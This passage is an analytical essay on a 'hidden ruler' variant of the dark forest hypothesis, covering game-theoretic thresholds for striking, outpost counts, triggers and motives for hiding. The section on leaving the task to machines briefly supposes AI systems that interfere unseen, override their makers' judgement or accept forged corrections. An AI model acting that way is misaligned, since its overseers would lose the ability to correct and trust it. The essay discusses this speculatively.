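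This result does not prove that striking is wrong or that any other course is right, and the same threshold of one half applies to cooperating and to doing nothing. Above the threshold, another course is better than striking under some beliefs about the unseen agents, but striking may still be better under others. The threshold applies to the probability that somebody unseen will act, which is smaller than the probability that somebody is there, and Dam does not estimate either. The results also do not cover a civilisation that knows every course except one would destroy it.

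Being seen can sometimes help the striker. In one of Dam's examples, a strong hostile power is about to use its only attack on the civilisation. If the civilisation strikes, it also reveals itself to a weak hostile power, which attacks first with a 10% chance of success. The strong power then uses its attack elsewhere because its target is slightly less likely to still be alive. On average, the civilisation is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it neither strikes nor reveals itself. The case is contrived, but it shows that the presence of witnesses is not enough to determine whether a civilisation should strike.

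If unseen agents never help, the threshold for striking or doing nothing stays below one half, but the threshold for cooperating can be much higher when the neighbour reliably cooperates in return and this makes both safe. In Dam's example it is 0.85 over sixty later steps. An ambitious ruler with a trustworthy neighbour would therefore have a stronger case for an alliance than for an attack, although P2 is about neighbours who cannot be trusted to stay friendly.

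### Who would bear the cost

Attacking has drawbacks, and so does punishing an attacker, so each civilisation might prefer to leave the job to somebody else. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses this as a volunteer's dilemma, like that of neighbours who all hear a burglar alarm and each hope someone else will ring the police. In the paper's version, many civilisations have discovered a planet and any of them can attack it anonymously. If at least one does, each gains v, but an attacker also loses c.

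In some equilibria, one civilisation always launches and the rest rely on it. In an equilibrium where all behave alike, each must be indifferent between launching and waiting. Launching is worth v − c for certain, while waiting is worth v if at least one other civilisation launches and nothing otherwise. The two are equal when the chance that none of the others launches is c/v.

Suppose the cost c is a tenth of the gain v. With two possible attackers, each launches with a 90% chance, and the planet is destroyed 99% of the time. With ten, each launches with a 23% chance, and with a thousand, only about one time in 400. Yet the exposed planet's chance of destruction falls only to about 90%, because the chance that at least one civilisation launches approaches 1 − c/v. Navarro and Pereau also have a game in which any civilisation that reveals its position faces immediate destruction, and in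 that game staying hidden is always better.

A first mover that thinks it is alone must bear the whole burden of any strike on a newcomer. If it suspects that others are watching the same newcomer, it has a reason to wait for one of them to strike.

The same reasoning weakens the threat from witnesses. A witness might punish an attacker because it fears being the next victim, or because it valued the species that died. But doing so would expose it, and it might hope another witness would take the risk. If each witness would lose half as much by punishing the attacker as it would gain, the chance that anyone does so falls towards 50% as the number of witnesses grows. If the loss is greater than the gain, nobody does it.

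In Ou's *Dark Forest Theory*, by contrast, witnesses act independently, and each extra one makes striking less attractive. Ou also ran two simulations in which a strike could expose the attacker to everyone. In one, a hundred civilisations inherited habits from the survivors of earlier rounds. A tenth of them were hostile, and strikes succeeded 70% of the time. With those numbers, striking is the risk-dominant choice in Ou's two-player game, but in the simulation the habit of striking shrank to at most 2% of civilisations in every run. Most strikes killed civilisations that had not found the striker, so they prevented few attacks, while failures and exposure hurt the strikers. The habit lasted only when three in ten civilisations were hostile, strikes worked 95% of the time and nobody else could see them.

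In Ou's other simulation, the civilisations grew at different rates and calculated whether to strike. Those that were not hostile typically struck 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller, 1% of those about their own size, and none that were larger. They attacked the weak because doing so took almost no resources. Overall, they typically struck 36% of the civilisations they found. This fell to 14% when every strike had a 60% chance of revealing the attacker to everyone, and to 1% when Ou made strikes take a hundred times more resources.

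A hidden ruler resembles the large civilisations in the second simulation, which became more careful when there were witnesses but not peaceful. That simulation's numbers come from settings that Ou chose, so they show only that such behaviour is possible. But both simulations fit the idea that fear of witnesses matters least to a civilisation that is far stronger than its neighbours and can strike without being seen.

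### How sure a ruler would have to be

How confident a ruler must be that no one is watching before it strikes depends on how much it would lose by waiting and how much a witness could take from it. In the two-period example of a leader and a newcomer, attacking was worth 1.88 to the leader. If there is a probability w that a witness would take everything from the leader, attacking is worth 1.88 × (1 − w).

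| Leader's chance of beating the newcomer later | Most that waiting can be worth | Greatest chance of punishment at which it should attack | How sure it must be of escaping punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 36% | 64% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 85% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 4% | 96% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the newcomer would eventually contest everything the leader has. If the leader also has possessions worth 100 that a witness could take but the newcomer never could, then even in the top row the leader should attack only if the chance of punishment is below 0.7%. A leader with a million stars has little reason to risk losing them all if it only fears losing a few to the newcomer. The case for attacking is much stronger if it expects the newcomer to take most of its territory.

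Strong defences would not help the case for attacking, because they would reduce the threat from newcomers as well as from witnesses. Witnesses would be more dangerous if technology has no ceiling, since an older one could be far stronger than the ruler. With a ceiling, the worst the ruler could face is a technological equal with more territory.

A policy of suppression needs many attacks, and each is another chance to be seen. The risks do not simply add up, though, because they all depend on whether a capable witness is within reach. Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 5% chance of such a witness, which would notice and punish any given attack 10% of the time. The first attack then carries a 0.5% risk of punishment. Over fifty attacks the total risk is just under 5%, and it can never exceed 5% however many more follow. If the ruler goes unpunished for all fifty, and any reply has had time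 to arrive, it can lower its estimate of the chance that a witness exists to about 0.03%. The early attacks are therefore the hardest to justify, since surviving them gives the ruler much more confidence about the rest.

Before its first attack, the ruler has to rely on other evidence. It can learn little from a silent sky, for the same reason that we can learn little from one. Unlike us, it knows that it has spread to many stars and nobody has stopped it. An older ruler with a similar policy would have intervened before then, so the lack of interference is good evidence that no other suppressor is nearby. It is much weaker evidence against a power that tolerates expansion but would punish an extermination, or against one too distant to have noticed anything yet. The attack itself could provoke such a power to respond.

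How the ruler attacks matters as much as how confident it is. Possible witnesses are a reason not to attack, and also a reason for any attacker to avoid being seen. Bombarding a planet with objects moving at half the speed of light would be hard to pass off as an accident. If the ruler instead sabotaged a rocket so that it exploded on the launch pad, the explosion would be invisible from the next star and would not puzzle anyone who did see it. Sabotage works only if the ruler has machines close to the newcomer and starts early enough.

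## Finding rivals in time and keeping the policy

Under P3, the first mover can find and stop each newcomer in time, for as long as newcomers keep appearing. The faster a newcomer becomes dangerous, the closer the first mover's machines have to be.

### How many outposts the ruler needs

Suppose an outpost d light-years away detects a newcomer's first radio signal and launches a weapon that travels at a tenth of light speed. The signal takes d years to reach the outpost and the weapon takes 10d years to reach the newcomer, for a total of 11d years. If newcomers become dangerous 200 years after their first signal, every star must have an outpost within 200/11, or about 18, light-years.

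*The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé, Jardine and colleagues, 2023) lists 371 stars within 10 parsecs (32.6 light-years) of the Sun. At that density, a sphere with a radius of 18 light-years contains about 64 stars. If the Galaxy has a hundred billion stars and each outpost covers 64 of them, the ruler needs about 1.6 billion outposts. Spheres leave gaps unless they overlap, and even the most efficient regular arrangement takes 46% more of them, which raises the total to about 2.3 billion. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) gives a range of 200 to 400 billion stars, which would require roughly 4.5 to 9 billion outposts.

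If newcomers become dangerous after T years and the weapon travels at a fraction v of light speed, an outpost can protect stars up to T/(1 + 1/v) light-years away. The table assumes a hundred billion stars.

| Weapon speed, as a share of light speed | Reach with 200 years (light-years) | Outposts needed | Reach with 1,000 years (light-years) | Outposts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 2.3 billion | 91 | 18 million |
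| 50% | 67 | 46 million | 333 | 370,000 |
| 90% | 95 | 16 million | 474 | 130,000 |
| 100% (a laser) | 100 | 14 million | 500 | 110,000 |

Even a laser can protect stars only out to half as many light-years as there are years available, because the news has to reach the laser and the beam then has to travel back. Having 1,000 years instead of 200 cuts the number of outposts needed by a factor of 125, nearly as much as replacing the ruler's slowest weapons with ones nine times faster.

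The 200 years is only a guess. Guglielmo Marconi sent the first radio message in 1895, so on Earth the period would end in 2095. An outpost would have less time, because it would not hear the first message. The distances calculated by Sheikh and colleagues imply that, from 18 light-years away, instruments like ours would miss our phone networks but could pick up NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft. We have sent signals that strong only since the 1960s. An outpost with our equipment would therefore lose about 70 of its 200 years, its reach would fall to 12 light-years, and the ruler would need more than 8 billion outposts.

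With these figures, the outpost has time for only one shot. Seeing whether the weapon worked takes another d years, and a second weapon takes 10d years to arrive, which brings the total to 22d years. To have time for both shots, the outpost must be within 9 light-years, and the ruler needs about 18 billion outposts.

Building this many is easier than it sounds. With the doubling that Tipler described, 32 rounds of copying produce enough probes for 2.3 billion outposts, and only five more produce one for every star. A ruler that can build the outposts can therefore put a machine at every star, and then it no longer has to worry about weapon speed. But it has more machines to maintain and more waste heat to hide.

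The ruler may also have far fewer stars to watch. In *UFOs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers how aliens could be near Earth in a universe that looks dead. He supposes that life starts only about once per million galaxies, and that rocks knocked off its first planet carry it to the cloud where the Sun and thousands of other stars are forming. Life then spreads among those stars. The first civilisation to arise there would need only a few thousand outposts, one for each sibling star. It would have to trace the stars, which have since drifted apart, but that should be easier than policing the whole Galaxy. The scenario's weak point is its assumption that life survived a journey of millions of years on a rock.

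### Choosing when to act

The ruler can gain time by choosing an earlier trigger, but then it will act against more species that would never have threatened it.

| Trigger | When it happened on Earth | Where the ruler has to watch from | False alarms | Time left before danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | About 4 billion years ago | Far away | Almost every case | Billions of years |
| Radio | 1895 | Within about 18 light-years | Species that never leave their planet | 200 years |
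| Spaceflight | 1957 | The same planetary system | Species that never leave their star | About 140 years |
| Interstellar probe | Not yet | The same system and its neighbours | Harmless explorers | Only the probe's travel time |

Destroying every planet with life is the ruler's safest option, but also its most wasteful. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer cite an estimate of up to 300 million habitable planets in the Galaxy. If all of them have life and 1,000 produce civilisations, the ruler would destroy 300,000 living worlds for every civilisation it stopped. Life on Earth has survived, so the ruler has evidently not done this here.

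A ruler that acted on signs appearing after life but before radio would have more time than one that waited for radio, but it would often be wrong. Sheikh and colleagues mention signs of human activity thousands of years older than radio. Methane in the air fell about 12,800 years ago, perhaps partly because people had hunted large animals to extinction, and farming may have changed carbon dioxide and methane levels 6,000 to 7,000 years ago. A ruler that reacted to farming would have about 6,000 years to act. With weapons at a tenth of light speed, its outposts could each cover 545 light-years, and it would need fewer than 100,000 of them. But scientists still debate how far humans caused these changes, even though they have the whole planet to study, and the ruler would be looking from hundreds of light-years away.

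Spaceflight is a better sign of danger than radio but harder to detect. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that instruments like ours could detect a Voyager probe's transmitter from just under a light-year away, but the International Space Station crossing the Sun from only 1.3 times the Earth–Sun distance. A ruler that waits for spaceflight therefore needs machines in the newcomer's own system.

The ruler can wait, at the latest, until a species launches an interstellar probe, and waiting that long lets it leave alone every species that stays home. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 40 years to reach a star 4 light-years away. Machines at that star would see the launch after 4 years and have 36 more to prepare. This works only if the ruler has machines at every star the probe might go to and notices the launch. The ruler could easily miss a probe as small as the 10-kilogram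 ones that Ivliev describes.

A ruler could also react to how fast a species is growing. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 2011 warning by Seth Baum and colleagues that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, in case someone attacks us before we become a threat. This trigger would spare slow-growing species, but fast-growing ones would leave the ruler the least time to respond.

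A sensible ruler would probably use two triggers, sending a watcher when it finds life and acting only when that life reaches a later stage. Even 300 million living planets would need only 300 million watchers, about an eighth of the 2.3 billion outposts in the first calculation, and each would be close enough to act within days. The policy that uses the fewest resources then also has few false alarms. The drawback is that somebody on one of those planets might eventually find the machines nearby.

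### Could a newcomer hide, and who would do the killing?

A newcomer that suspected the truth might try to keep quiet, but this would probably not work. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith objects to the dark forest because space is mostly transparent, so a big enough telescope would find civilisations that send no messages. He roughly estimates that seeing details one centimetre across on a planet 10 light-years away would take a network of telescopes the size of Saturn's orbit. Seeing details a kilometre across, enough to make out a city, would take a network 100,000 times smaller, or tens of thousands of kilometres wide, which is less than the distance to the Moon. The network would also have to gather enough light from a very dim planet. If that proved too difficult, a civilisation could send probes.

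Smith's point makes Liu's story much less plausible, because in it the strongest powers in the universe overlook humanity until someone broadcasts its location. It helps the first mover, since finding newcomers becomes the easy part of P3. But it also makes hiding harder for a ruler, whose distant equals could build the same telescopes.

Smith also asks who would do the killing. If fear stops everyone from building huge structures and powerful ships, nobody may have the means to exterminate anyone. But killing a young species probably would not take a visible industry. Projectiles with a total mass of 100 tonnes, moving at half the speed of light, would strike a planet with about 50 times the yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Accelerating them would take at least as much energy as humanity now uses in two years, which the Sun gives off in a few millionths of a second. A machine already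 in the newcomer's system would need even less energy, since it could spend centuries steering an asteroid towards the planet. Smith's question is harder to answer when the target is a mature civilisation.

### Attack against defence

There is a good argument that mature civilisations are very difficult to conquer. It imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, each belonging to a civilisation that has reached the limits of known physics. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

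- Lasers give no warning. A beam of 10³⁵ watts, perhaps a hundredth of a galaxy's starlight, could blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or planet on a predictable path but not a habitat that changes course now and then.
- Projectiles can steer towards moving targets. At 90% of light speed, though, they arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender does not have to destroy them, only blind them or push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them did.
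- Invasion ships have to brake. Their exhaust points at the defender for thousands of years, and they then have to fight an opponent whose factories are all nearby.

A defender that scatters into billions of moving habitats could survive, and the attacker would use more resources in the war than it could gain. The universe would end up divided among civilisations, each keeping the galaxies it reached first.

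This conclusion assumes that the two sides are about equally strong and well prepared. An attacker with a far larger industry might send more projectiles than the defender could stop. By this argument, the defender also has only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, where an attacker's information is years old instead of millions of years old.

Above all, a species on one planet has none of the defences that make a mature civilisation safe. Its planet cannot dodge, and anyone can calculate where it will be. If an outpost 18 light-years away fires a projectile at 90% of light speed, the projectile arrives only two years after the light from its launch. At a tenth of light speed, the light arrives about 160 years ahead, but a species that has only just discovered radio is unlikely to notice it.

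The advantage of defence still causes trouble for the ruler, because a newcomer may be too scattered to kill by the time it can threaten anyone. A species could plausibly put self-sufficient habitats on shifting orbits around its own star within a thousand years of its first radio, and perhaps long before it could travel to another star. A ruler that means to kill the newcomer would then have to act before it scatters. One that means only to confine it has longer, because it can block ships as they leave.

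### Gaps in the coverage

In the calculation so far, the ruler's outposts cover everything. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer simulated how civilisations might spread, and found that even a dominant one leaves gaps in its coverage. Their galaxy is a flat disc with 200 habitable planets. Each inhabited planet has a population, an environment and a level of technology, which affect one another. Once population and technology pass a threshold, the planet sends settlers to its nearest neighbour, up to a fixed number of times.

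If someone already lives there, the fight follows equations by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which each side's losses depend on the other's numbers and effectiveness. In one example, 2,000 fighters face 3,000 who are a third as effective. The smaller force wins with 1,000 fighters left.

When each planet could send out two, three or four colonies, a lone civilisation expanded, shrank and then levelled off. It held nearly the whole galaxy indefinitely only when there was no limit on colonies. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer also simulated two civilisations, which divided the galaxy about equally if they started at similar times. If one started somewhat earlier, it either wiped out the other or left it with a few planets. The smaller civilisation survived when the larger one's nearby planets had used up their colonisation attempts, or had only neighbours where colonies kept dying out.

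Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer see this as support for the zoo hypothesis, which is a generous reading because nobody in the model chooses to spare anyone. The result also has little bearing on a hidden ruler, whose machines would need only some raw material and energy, not a habitable planet, and which would have no reason to stop after four attempts. Naudé describes another model with similar gaps, in which huge voids separate densely settled regions and Earth might be in one of the voids. A ruler looking for newcomers would deliberately watch those voids.

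The simulations show that filling a galaxy is different from keeping it full. Suppose a ruler has 2.3 billion outposts and each lasts a million years on average. About 2,300 fail every year. Neighbouring outposts are about 28 light-years apart, so the nearest one detects the loss after 28 years, and a replacement arrives 280 years later. At any moment, some 700,000 outposts are missing, which is only 0.03% of the total, and a newcomer would be very unlikely to arise in one of those gaps. Random failures are therefore a minor problem, but a fault that disabled every outpost in a region at once would be serious.

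### One policy for millions of years

The outposts also have to keep following the policy, and each has to decide alone. A message takes 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy and the reply takes as long again, so an outpost on the far side would wait 200,000 years for an answer, which is most of the time our species has existed. It wouldn't have time to ask someone closer either, because an outpost 18 light-years from a newcomer needs all of its 200 years for the signal to arrive and the weapon to make the journey.

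Long gaps between newcomers make the policy harder to keep. Suppose it has a 1% chance of collapsing in any million years. If the Galaxy produces 1,000 civilisations, the average wait between newcomers is 5 million years, and the policy has a 95% chance of lasting that long. If the Galaxy produces only 100, the average wait is 50 million years and the chance falls to 61%.

Forgan expects several separate groups in the Galaxy and doubts that any of them would stay the same. Customs change with time, and a group that once took its treaties seriously may abandon them as its membership changes or when its environment puts it under pressure.

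Lane (2025) is more optimistic about unity. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, he argues that an advanced civilisation would hide while gathering information from inhabited planets, and would end potential rivals before they became an immediate danger. This is very nearly the hidden ruler argument. He expects the civilisation's members to live for thousands of years, because biologists have already lengthened the lives of mice, worms and fruit flies, in one case tenfold. Such long-lived people would care more about distant threats, and their civilisation would probably be stable and far-sighted.

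Long lives would remove one cause of drift, the replacement of each generation by the next. But a person who lives for 10,000 years can still change her mind, and two people living 50,000 light-years apart are unlikely to change theirs together. Lane also assumes that a civilisation acts as a single agent towards outsiders, whatever its internal divisions, because he could not build a useful theory otherwise. That is a reasonable starting point, but it takes for granted the unity that P3 requires.

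A breakaway colony would be a worse problem than any newcomer. If each of 2.3 billion outposts has a one-in-a-billion chance of rebelling in any thousand years, there will be two or three rebellions per thousand years and about 2,300 per million. A rebel starts with the ruler's own technology and knows where the other outposts are. It also has about 300 years to prepare its defences, since its neighbours need 28 years to see the revolt and their ships need another 280 to arrive.

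If defence has the advantage, neighbouring outposts may never retake a system that rebels. The rebels would be unable to take the neighbours' systems for the same reason, so each revolt could end with a small independent enclave surrounded by loyal outposts. The ruler could still suppress newcomers elsewhere, but it could no longer count on defeating rebels that built in the open.

In a post on UFOs, Hanson imagines an alien civilisation with a rule against visible expansion, probably enforced by a strong central government. The distant government fears that its representatives near Earth might "go native" and let humans talk them into expanding, so it has them follow a simple plan approved long ago. Hanson adds that such an old and centralised civilisation may have lost much of its flexibility. Rigid instructions prevent disloyalty but leave local agents unable to adapt when something unexpected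 happens.

### Leaving it to machines

An obvious solution is to give the task to machines that cannot abandon the policy. Naudé expects any advanced civilisation we meet to be an artificial intelligence already. He extends to other planets forecasts about AI on Earth, in which machines reach human-level intelligence, improve themselves rapidly, and within about forty years of becoming superintelligent form a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton then spreads through its galaxy over perhaps millions of years.

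Even if this happened on every planet, it would not settle the question. A singleton can run one planet because its parts can communicate in a fraction of a second. If it spread over the Galaxy, it would become billions of copies that have to act separately, and they would stay united only if they still reasoned alike after millions of years of different experiences. Naudé also concedes that human bias may distort the whole account. Artificial minds did not evolve by competing for food and territory, so they might prefer to cooperate with others or avoid them.

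The machines could be just an automated government, built only to limit the technology of every species it reaches, including its own makers. The makers may have feared that advanced technology would kill them. They could then live on for millions of years as a simple people travelling slowly between the stars, long after their machines had gone ahead. Such a system would have no goal of expanding or trading and no politics of its own. One version of the idea predicts that humans will never build an unrestricted superintelligence. The machines could interfere without our noticing, because we understand so little of what happens inside our own AI models.

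The makers would have to control AI well enough to build a system that stays exactly as they intended for ever, and then use that ability to give up nearly everything else it could bring them. This seems very unlikely for any particular species, but as with deadly probes, only one species has to do it, provided it comes first.

Copying errors are not the main danger to such a system. At 2,300 replacements a year, the machines would make about 230 billion copies in 100 million years. A 64-bit checksum misses about one random error in 18 billion billion, so even if every copy contained an error, the chance that any went undetected would be about one in 80 million.

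The harder problem is writing the rule, because the makers would have to define a dangerous rival for species they had never met. If they chose radio as the sign, the machines might ignore a civilisation that lived under the ice of a frozen moon and communicated by sound. If they told the machines to use their judgement, billions of machines would interpret a vague instruction for millions of years, and some might decide that their makers had been wrong. The makers could send a correction, but it would take up to 100,000 years to arrive, and machines that accept corrections would also accept a forged one from any rebel that had learned how to sign it.

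## Why a dominant civilisation would hide

P4, the premise that a first mover is better off unseen, is the least obvious of the six. A first mover could carry out the whole policy of suppression in plain view, and a civilisation strong enough to rule its region seems to have nobody to hide from. Being seen can also deter. Police forces paint most of their patrol cars in bright colours because the sight of one prevents crimes that an unmarked car could only interrupt.

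The dilemma can be resolved if the dominant civilisation might be weaker than one it has never met, or if secrecy is useful for a reason other than fear. Defenders of the argument and of related ideas have suggested several motives for hiding.

| Motive | Whom the ruler hides from | When it could stop hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about its own rank | Distant civilisations it has never met | Perhaps never |
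| Keeping to an unspoken truce | Distant equals | When somebody else breaks the truce |
| Surprise | Newcomers | After it has stopped them |
| Study | Newcomers | When it has nothing more to learn from them |
| Control over its own colonies | Its own members | Perhaps never |
| Stopping runaways | Species ahead of its frontier | When it has surrounded them |

Some defenders add that an advanced civilisation may have motives we cannot imagine. That possibility does not support P4, because such motives could just as easily lead it to show itself.

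### Threats that nobody hears

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes or destroys things regardless of what the victim wants, from coercion, which makes the victim prefer to obey. A prison can serve either purpose. It holds many criminals if it succeeds at keeping them off the streets, but very few if it succeeds at deterring crime.

Coercion works only if the target knows what the coercer wants. Schelling (1980) points out that a kidnapper who cannot reach the victim's family cannot collect a ransom. Similarly, a dominant civilisation that hides cannot coerce newcomers because it cannot tell them its demands.

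The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the problem with a secret deterrent. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will kill everyone on Earth if anyone attacks it with nuclear weapons, but it has not yet told the Americans. The machine would have been a perfect deterrent, but it can't deter the Americans because they don't know it exists.

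This does not refute P4, because brute force alone is enough for suppression. Schelling notes that almost any aim except keeping people out, driving them away or killing them requires the victim to do something. A ruler can destroy a species or wreck its starships without its cooperation.

A hidden ruler does have to act far more often than a visible one, though. Suppose 1,000 species would eventually reach the trigger. A hidden ruler has to stop all of them, and if each has a 0.1% chance of escaping, one will probably escape. If a visible ruler announces its rule and 95% of the species obey, it has to stop only the other 50, but they have had time to prepare. If preparing raises each one's chance of escape to 2%, one will probably escape too, and the two policies are equally safe. In this example, hiding is safer only if a warning would make a newcomer more than twenty times as likely to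 escape. Even then, the hidden ruler has to attack 1,000 times instead of 50, and a witness could notice any of those attacks.

An openly declared rule has to be precise, and that is a weakness. Schelling advises attaching a threat to visible acts, not intentions, and leaving little room for judgement about when to carry it out. Otherwise both sides will look for an excuse to avoid a fight when the time comes. But with a precise limit, the other side knows how far it can go. If the ruler forbade starships, a newcomer could spend 10,000 years building fortified habitats around its own star and launch its first starship when it was ready for war. Schelling describes this kind of evasion, in which the threatened side advances in steps too small to provoke the punishment. A hidden ruler avoids this problem because a newcomer cannot plan around a limit it does not know exists.

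In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long discuss when a state should keep a military capability secret. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed it, the Americans lost much of this ability and needed years to recover some of it. Green and Long recommend secrecy when a capability is hard to replace and easy to counter. They say a state can reveal a capability that it could replace or that its opponent would be slow to counter, and they conclude that states are in fact more likely to reveal such capabilities.

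By this standard, the ruler has little reason to hide from a species with steam engines, which could not counter the ruler's weapons even if it knew exactly how they worked. Surprise becomes valuable later, when a species could respond to a warning by scattering into space. A ruler that acts early could therefore be open, while one that prefers to wait gains much more from secrecy.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) describes a similar conflict between two uses of strength. Before a war, a strong state wants its opponent to know its strength, because it will get a better deal. If war comes, it would prefer the opponent to have underestimated it. A state has to weigh the better deal against the surprise, but a ruler that never intends to make a deal can hide its strength without giving up a better deal.

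### A game in which nobody knows who is strongest

A simple game illustrates the doubt about rank. N players are in separate rooms. One is the strongest, but nobody, including that player, knows which. Each player chooses to expand or hide. If the strongest expands, it gets a large prize L and everyone else gets nothing. If it hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize s and everyone who expanded gets nothing, presumably because the strongest destroys anyone it can see.

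If all the players hide, each gets s. A player that expanded instead would have a 1/N chance of being the strongest and getting L, and would otherwise get nothing. It would get L/N on average, so "all hide" is a Nash equilibrium when L is at most N × s.

If all the players expand, each has a 1/N chance of winning L. A player that switched to hiding would get something only if it was the strongest, and it would then get s instead of L. So "all expand" is an equilibrium whenever L is greater than s.

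With 100 players, a small prize of 1 and a large prize of 50, both are equilibria. Hiding is better for everyone, since each player gets 1 instead of an average of 0.5, but a player who expects the others to expand should expand too. Suppose each of the others hides with probability h. Expanding is still worth L/N. A player who hides gets s if it is the strongest, and if it is not, it gets s only when the strongest player hides. Hiding is therefore worth s × (1 + (N − 1)h)/N, which is more than L/N when

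h > (L/s − 1)/(N − 1)

With these numbers, hiding is the better choice if the others hide with a probability above 49/99, or about 0.49. The equilibrium would still hold with a few reckless players. If 10 of the 100 always expanded, the other 90 would still do better by hiding.

Civilisations that dislike risk would hide much more readily. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss, even if winning would triple it. One way to model this is to value a prize by its square root, so that a prize four times as large is only twice as good. The table shows how likely the others must be to hide before a player should hide too.

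| Large prize (small prize = 1, 100 players) | Player who cares only about the average | Player who values the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 200 | Never hides | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | Never hides | 0.70 |
| 20,000 | Never hides | Never hides |

The obvious objection is that the large prize, L, should be enormous, because stars burn whether or not anybody uses them and a galaxy full of hiding civilisations wastes nearly all of its energy. If L is greater than N × s, expansion creates more in total, and a winner could share the prize and leave everyone better off. With L = 200, an equal share would be 2, twice what each player gets when all hide.

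A winning civilisation would have no reason to share the stars afterwards, and a civilisation cannot negotiate in advance without revealing itself. Fearon identified the same commitment problem between states. Without a binding promise to share, civilisations that care only about their average payoff expand anyway, while cautious ones stay hidden and leave the stars unused.

### How sure the ruler would be

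The game explains why civilisations that know nothing about each other might hide, so it models the dark forest better than it models a hidden ruler. A player who knows it is the strongest expands, because it gets the large prize, L, instead of s. Even an uncertain player should expand if everyone else is hiding and its chance of being the strongest is above s/L, which is 2% when L is 50.

A civilisation could reach that level of confidence quickly. If a player learns that it is stronger than k of the others, perhaps by defeating them, its chance of being the strongest of all is (k + 1)/N. After two victories this is 3%, and the player should come out of hiding. A player whose utility is the square root of the prize needs a chance of about 14%, which takes fourteen victories. A civilisation that successfully suppressed others would therefore tend to stop hiding.

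The ruler may learn much less than this from its victories, because the calculation treats each opponent as a random draw from all the players. But the ruler's opponents are newcomers, which are weak because they are young. Defeating a thousand of them gives it no evidence about a civilisation in another galaxy that set out a hundred million years before the ruler did.

So P4 works best if the players are rulers of separate regions, each dominant in its own region and unaware of the others. But then a player who shows itself is less clearly going to lose everything. If defence beats attack across the space between galaxies, a distant equal could see the ruler clearly but do very little to harm it.

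P2 and P4 are also in tension here. A ceiling on technology gives the ruler its best reason to stop newcomers, but if defence has the advantage, the ruler then has little to hide from. Without a ceiling, an older civilisation could be overwhelmingly dangerous, but newcomers would not be. A ruler has strong reasons both to hide and to stop newcomers only if it does not know whether there is a ceiling, or if attack beats defence even between equals. A young first mover could plausibly be uncertain about the ceiling, but this is harder to believe of one that has studied physics for millions of years.

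How much doubt justifies hiding depends on what the ruler would give up. Suppose an open ruler could use all the light of the Galaxy's stars, about 10³⁷ watts, and a hidden one a thousandth of it. If value is proportional to energy, the ruler loses 99.9% of the possible value by hiding, so hiding is worthwhile only if showing itself would almost certainly be fatal. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in energy is equally valuable. Starting from the roughly 20 trillion watts humanity uses, the open ruler could achieve 23.7 such increases and the hidden one 20.7, or 87% as many. The ruler should then hide if that would save it from a chance of destruction above 13%. P4 is therefore much easier to accept for a civilisation that gains less and less from extra energy than for one that values every extra watt equally.

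A dominant civilisation might hide even without fearing a specific enemy, as part of a truce in which distant civilisations all leave their stars untouched. Countries mostly leave international waters alone in a similar way, partly because they expect the others to unite against anyone who seized them. A truce between civilisations would be easy to monitor, since a breach would be visible from far away. It would be hard to establish, because the parties have never met and cannot tell whether a dark region contains another party to the truce or nobody. A coalition against a rule-breaker might also take hundreds of millions of years to assemble.

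### Selection for quiet species

Attacks on conspicuous species could leave mostly quiet survivors, even if no species has worked out that hiding is wise. The physicist Adrian Kent develops this idea in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011). He considers a universe in which life is fairly common, species from different planets sometimes meet, and these meetings often end in extinction. Some of the survivors will have hidden on purpose, but others will have lacked the initiative to send messages or leave home. Kent wrote the paper in 2005 and posted it online after noticing similar papers by Beatriz Gato-Rivera, who had suggested that all advanced civilisations choose to be undetectable.

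Hart's objection to universal choices applies to that suggestion. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even a mechanism that silenced 99% of civilisations would hardly help explain why we see none, since 100 out of 10,000 would still be visible. The objection is slightly weaker against selection, which removes the civilisations that would otherwise stay visible.

Kent acknowledges that an attacker has trouble staying hidden, because anyone who had been watching the victim will notice that it has gone silent and may look for the culprit nearby. The attacker could leave the victim's transmitters running, but then the planet stays conspicuous and the sky is no quieter. It could make the victim appear to have destroyed itself, but observers would grow suspicious if several species in one area seemed to do so within a short time.

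That last problem depends on how many civilisations the Galaxy produces. If it produces 1,000 over 5 billion years, the apparent suicides will be about 5 million years apart, and few observers will be watching long enough to see two. If it produces 100,000, they will be about 50,000 years apart, and the cover story will become less believable.

Kent also notices that fear of attack can remove the threat that justifies it. If every hunter worries that another will catch it in the act, none attacks, and a noisy species can go on broadcasting in safety. He avoids this contradiction by supposing that species differ in how cautious they are, so that selection suppresses conspicuous life without eliminating it. He admits that this might not be the most likely outcome even if many species compete.

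Selection has little effect on a first mover. By P1, its region contains no stronger hunter, so nothing there would destroy it for being loud. Selection would have to act among the rulers of different regions, and these meet so rarely that the universe has had time for very few rounds.

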